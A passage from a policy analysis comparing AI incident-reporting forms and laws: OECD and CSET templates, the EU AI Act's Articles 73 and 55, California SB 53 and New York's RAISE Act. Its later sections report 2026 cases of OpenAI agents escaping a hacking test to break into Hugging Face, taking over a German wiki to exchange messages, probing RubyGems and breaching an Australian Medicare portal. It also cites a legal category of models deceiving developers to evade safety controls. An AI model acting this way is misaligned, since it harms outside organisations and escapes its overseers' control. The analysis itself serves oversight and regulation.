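| Why the chatbot got the dose wrong | Optional, if linked to the data or model | Required | Not listed |
| Safeguards that failed | No separate question | Required | Not listed |
| Number of people affected | Optional | Required | Not listed |
| System card, model card and datasheet | Not requested | Required | Not requested |
| Action taken afterwards | Optional | Required | Not listed |

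The patient's daughter could complete the mandatory part of the OECD form in a few minutes. She might write that "a chatbot told my mother to double her medicine", tick physical harm, mark the chatbot as a direct cause, give her contact details and attach a screenshot. The office would learn that a chatbot had put someone in hospital, but nobody could warn its other users unless she named it or its name was visible in the screenshot.

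CSET's short public form would take her about as long, and it asks which system was involved, so it would be more useful if the office wants to spot a pattern. The OECD's requirement for supporting material would, however, give the office something to check.

A full CSET report from the software company would be far more informative. It would identify the model, so the regulator could warn other businesses using it, and explain which safeguard had failed. But the company may not hear of the incident until the family complains, and finding the cause could take weeks, so requiring every answer at once would delay the warning.

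A company could supply the names, version, date and place within minutes of learning about an incident, and these are enough to identify the product and start looking for similar reports. Determining the cause and the full extent of the harm takes much longer. A better first report would therefore require more identifying facts than the OECD does and far fewer findings than CSET does.

### When to report, and to whom

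The phased reporting that Wei and Heim suggest would make this division possible. While the company is still investigating, the government could use the early notice to decide whether to respond. Wei and Heim offer all their advice as considerations for policymakers.

Wei and Heim also stress clear thresholds. A rule can list the types of event that count, or it can define them by their outcome, by what the AI system did or by which procedure someone broke. Wei and Heim don't choose between these approaches for AI, and say the question needs more research. But they show how companies can exploit a badly drafted threshold. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then failed to report cases in which the thief had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed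 this loophole.

A clear threshold can also miss important events. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

Wei and Heim are less firm than CSET on near misses. They accept that reporting near misses could be mandatory, but note agreement in the literature that companies should not face punishment for reporting their own.

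They also suggest a single point of contact. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of many kinds of incident, and sends those about environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and those about railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. A similar office for AI would save a company from working out which agency to notify, which is part of the learning cost. It would help less if each agency then asked its own questions. Both the OECD and CSET let authorities adapt their lists, so a company working in several countries or industries could still face several versions of the form.

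Wei and Heim say they did not do a full cost-benefit analysis of AI incident reporting, and that other forms of oversight might achieve its goals better. The OECD and CSET papers also don't estimate how many hours their forms would take to complete. All three papers give reasons to keep reports simple, but none provides evidence on how much simplicity is worth giving up for a more informative report.

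### A short report with heavy duties around it

A proposal from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, shows that a short form can be part of a very demanding incident regime. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to write a "national security case" before releasing one to the public. In it, the developer would argue, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat, and might claim, for example, that it cannot help an amateur attack the electricity grid.

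After release, the company must report any event that weakens one of its claims. If the company finds someone using the system to plan such an attack, it has 24 hours to notify a government agency by telephone or on a short form. The form covers what happened, its effects and the company's response. The agency can then demand records and access to the AI system to find the cause, and can order other developers to fix the same weakness.

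Ortega argues that this gives companies a clearer test than the OECD's definition of a hazard, which depends on whether an event could plausibly lead to harm. Staff who discover a planned attack on a water plant may not know enough about water systems to judge quickly whether it could. With a national security case, the company does much of this analysis before an incident occurs.

Ortega also says the burden would be minimal for systems that pose no threat to national security. Developers of such systems might file few reports, but the developer of an advanced system would still have to write the case and test its claims, even if it never reported anything.

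The design also gives companies a reason to claim as little as possible, because fewer claims mean fewer reportable events. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims would make more events reportable, but they would also bring back some of the vagueness the proposal is supposed to remove, because staff would again have to judge whether an event weakened the claim. Ortega leaves open how much evidence that should take.

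## How do AI laws limit what must be reported?

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only the EU and China legally required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own reporting laws. The EU and the three states limit the number of reports mainly by covering only severe events and certain companies.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

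Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. The European Commission's *AI Act* page's examples of high-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. When a serious incident occurs, the provider must notify the authority that supervises such products in the country where it happened.

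The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty to report doesn't cover near misses or hazards. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or harmed people's shared interests across several EU countries. If the provider doesn't have all the facts yet, it can send an incomplete first report, a form of phased reporting.

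The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that might hide the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. This deadline gives authorities their own reason to avoid receiving many minor reports.

### What the draft guidance would change

The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for serious AI incidents in September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the official page for both documents, still had only the drafts at the end of May 2026. The draft guidance had blanks in place of some examples.

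Having to report harm that an AI system causes indirectly adds a lot of work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives an example in which an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on the result and the patient is harmed. The company that made the system, known as the provider, has no contact with the patient, so it depends on the hospital to notice the connection. The draft would give organisations that use high-risk systems 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. If the provider didn't answer within another 24 hours, the organisation using the system would take over the provider's reporting duties.

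Short deadlines can also produce reports that turn out to be unnecessary. An infrastructure failure counts only if it is irreversible, for example because a substation will take years to replace. Engineers may not know within two days whether a failure is irreversible, and under the draft, providers who are unsure should file an initial report.

The draft would narrow the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights to cases of significant interference on a large scale, although the Act doesn't say that a breach must be serious. The draft's stated reason is that authorities could otherwise receive "a flow of information on incidents that do not require any action". A recruitment system that excludes women would be reportable, but one person being wrongly refused a loan probably wouldn't be. Elsewhere, however, the draft uses a refused loan as an example of indirect harm.

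This limit would reduce the number of reports more than it would reduce the work of screening for reportable incidents. A lender, for example, has to compare thousands of decisions to find out whether its software rejects people from certain neighbourhoods, even if it ends up filing nothing.

### One incident under several EU laws

Article 73 also reduces the duty where another EU law already requires an equivalent report. If an AI system that helps run a power grid causes a serious outage, for example, the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires the power company to send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. Another directive, on the resilience of critical services, has its own 24-hour deadline. Under the draft guidance, Article 73 would require reports only of fundamental-rights harms in such sectors. If the system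 cut off poor districts first, that would still have to be reported to the AI authority.

The same reduction applies to many financial firms and to medical devices. Software that analyses scans is normally a medical device, so the misread scan in the Commission's example would usually be reported under medical-device law instead.

It also affects the pharmacy chatbot that told a patient to double her blood thinner. Her two nights in hospital would count as serious harm under the draft. But if the chatbot is a medical device, Article 73 leaves the reporting of her injury to medical-device law. If it isn't, it probably isn't on the high-risk list either, and Article 73 doesn't apply. In both cases, the AI authority might never hear about her injury.

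Makers of lifts and toys may still have to report the same incident under two laws, and AI reports can overlap with notices of personal data breaches. The draft acknowledges both overlaps and says the Commission will explain later how these duties fit together.

A single entry point would help with this, and the Commission proposed one in November 2025 in a separate Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Companies would file through a portal run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would pass each report to the right authorities. As proposed, the portal covered reports under laws on cybersecurity, data protection, finance and critical services, but not reports of serious incidents under the AI Act. A bank whose AI system leaked customer data could therefore report the leak through the portal but might still have to report any discrimination by the same system separately.

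### Why Article 73 has little effect yet

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Weeks before that date, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new timetable doesn't include Article 73, so the original date appears to stand. But the regulation postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

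The most natural reading is that Article 73 is in force but applies to almost nothing until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

The regulation justifies the delay partly by "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", which it attributes to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Both make it harder to build and approve a high-risk system. The regulation gives no evidence that incident reports were a large part of the burden, but in practice the delay has postponed them too.

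The regulation also removes one source of duplication by taking machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. It requires the Commission to add equivalent duties, including incident reporting, to machinery law by August 2028.

### The duty on the most capable models

A separate duty already applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act does not specify a number of days.

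The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, fills this gap. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It also tells developers to consider near misses when they reassess their own risks, but doesn't require them to report any. Developers can learn from their own near misses without filing thousands of forms, though they don't learn from one another's.

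The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. It makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. That reassurance may matter more than the length of the form, since fear of liability can discourage reporting. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

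It is unclear which incidents must be reported. The Act defines a serious incident for AI systems, but the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to the models inside them. Commission guidelines say that cybersecurity breaches count, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, that the guidelines aren't binding. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a model its developer is still testing. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before release and ties Article 55 to models on the market.

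### What industry and its critics want

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), a trade association for software companies, asked for a narrow threshold and no duplicate reports in its response to the Commission's draft. It argued that if companies had to report every time a model "hiccups", the system would become "noisy, costly, and less capable of spotting the serious incidents".

The overload argument is sound but limited, because neither the Act nor the draft requires companies to report every minor problem. The draft lists misclassifications and temporary downtime as incidents or malfunctions, but companies must report them only if they lead to one of the four serious harms. The BSA's announcement also gives no estimate of how many extra reports its members expect. The BSA's complaint about duplication is stronger, since the Commission acknowledges in its draft that some companies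 may have to report the same incident twice.

Critics of weak reporting have focused on the most capable models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to enforce the rules fully, using fines or removing models from the market if necessary. They also want the EU to be able to check what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations.

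Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers still partly decide what counts as compliance and don't have to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* questions whether people would apply the word "serious" consistently.

The BSA mainly fears that a vague threshold will make cautious companies report too much, while these critics are more concerned that companies will use the vagueness to report too little. A clearer threshold would help with both problems, but only an outside check would reveal incidents that a company had wrongly left out.

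### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of very large models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law, as passed in 2025, lists four kinds:

- someone dies or is injured because an outsider stole, altered or gained access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned
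- someone dies or is injured because the developer lost control of a model
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
- a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

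Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, also applies to developers of the largest models. Fischer and Presta write that it uses essentially the same definition as California but allows only 72 hours for reporting, as does the Illinois law that takes effect at the same time.

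| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Four kinds of serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | Serious incidents, perhaps including cyber breaches | "Without undue delay"; a set number of days under the Code | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
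| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Essentially the same incidents as California | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

New York's deadline is much shorter than California's usual one, but it should add little work overall because so few events qualify. Fischer and Presta say that no case of AI agents breaking out of their developers' control has yet clearly met the states' definition. On that evidence, the laws require almost no incident reports and provide almost no information. Companies still have to check each event against the definition, and this is most of the remaining work.

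To avoid duplicate reporting, SB 53 also lets California designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent, so a developer that follows the federal rule satisfies the state's requirement. This does not reduce anyone's work yet, because no federal law clearly requires companies to report the incidents SB 53 covers.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test of its hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, though legal writers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the hack arguably falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since it killed or injured nobody and did no serious damage to property or infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that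 future incidents may not be. Even if the Act didn't require the report, it was hardly defensive reporting in the usual sense, because a regulator would want to know about a hack of another company.

The record is less clear for an earlier incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange about 18,000 messages. On 7 September, The Next Web wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, says OpenAI didn't report the incident. The first account is more likely to be correct because it relies on a named official. But Regnier wouldn't say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the "undue delay" standard.

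Independent researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says that the agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that there was no formal report. An unclear reporting threshold best explains why. By OpenAI's account, nothing serious happened, and the Act doesn't require reports of failed attempts.

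The time needed to fill in a form does not explain any of these decisions well. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation, both of which took much more work than notifying a regulator. But OpenAI is a large company, so these cases are little evidence of how reporting burden will affect smaller providers once Article 73 applies to them.

A thin disclosure may not save much work. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient. By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in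 response. The companies could have included the number and locations in a first report and described the changes later.

In Australia, the main problem seems to have been the lack of a duty to report. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI had known for a month by then, and it sent the news to a general public inbox. Wei and Heim's July 2025 survey didn't list Australia among the jurisdictions that required AI incident reports, so OpenAI probably had no AI-specific deadline.

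OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. A law requiring an incomplete first report within a few days would have shortened that delay, and the emailed report would have taken minutes to write.
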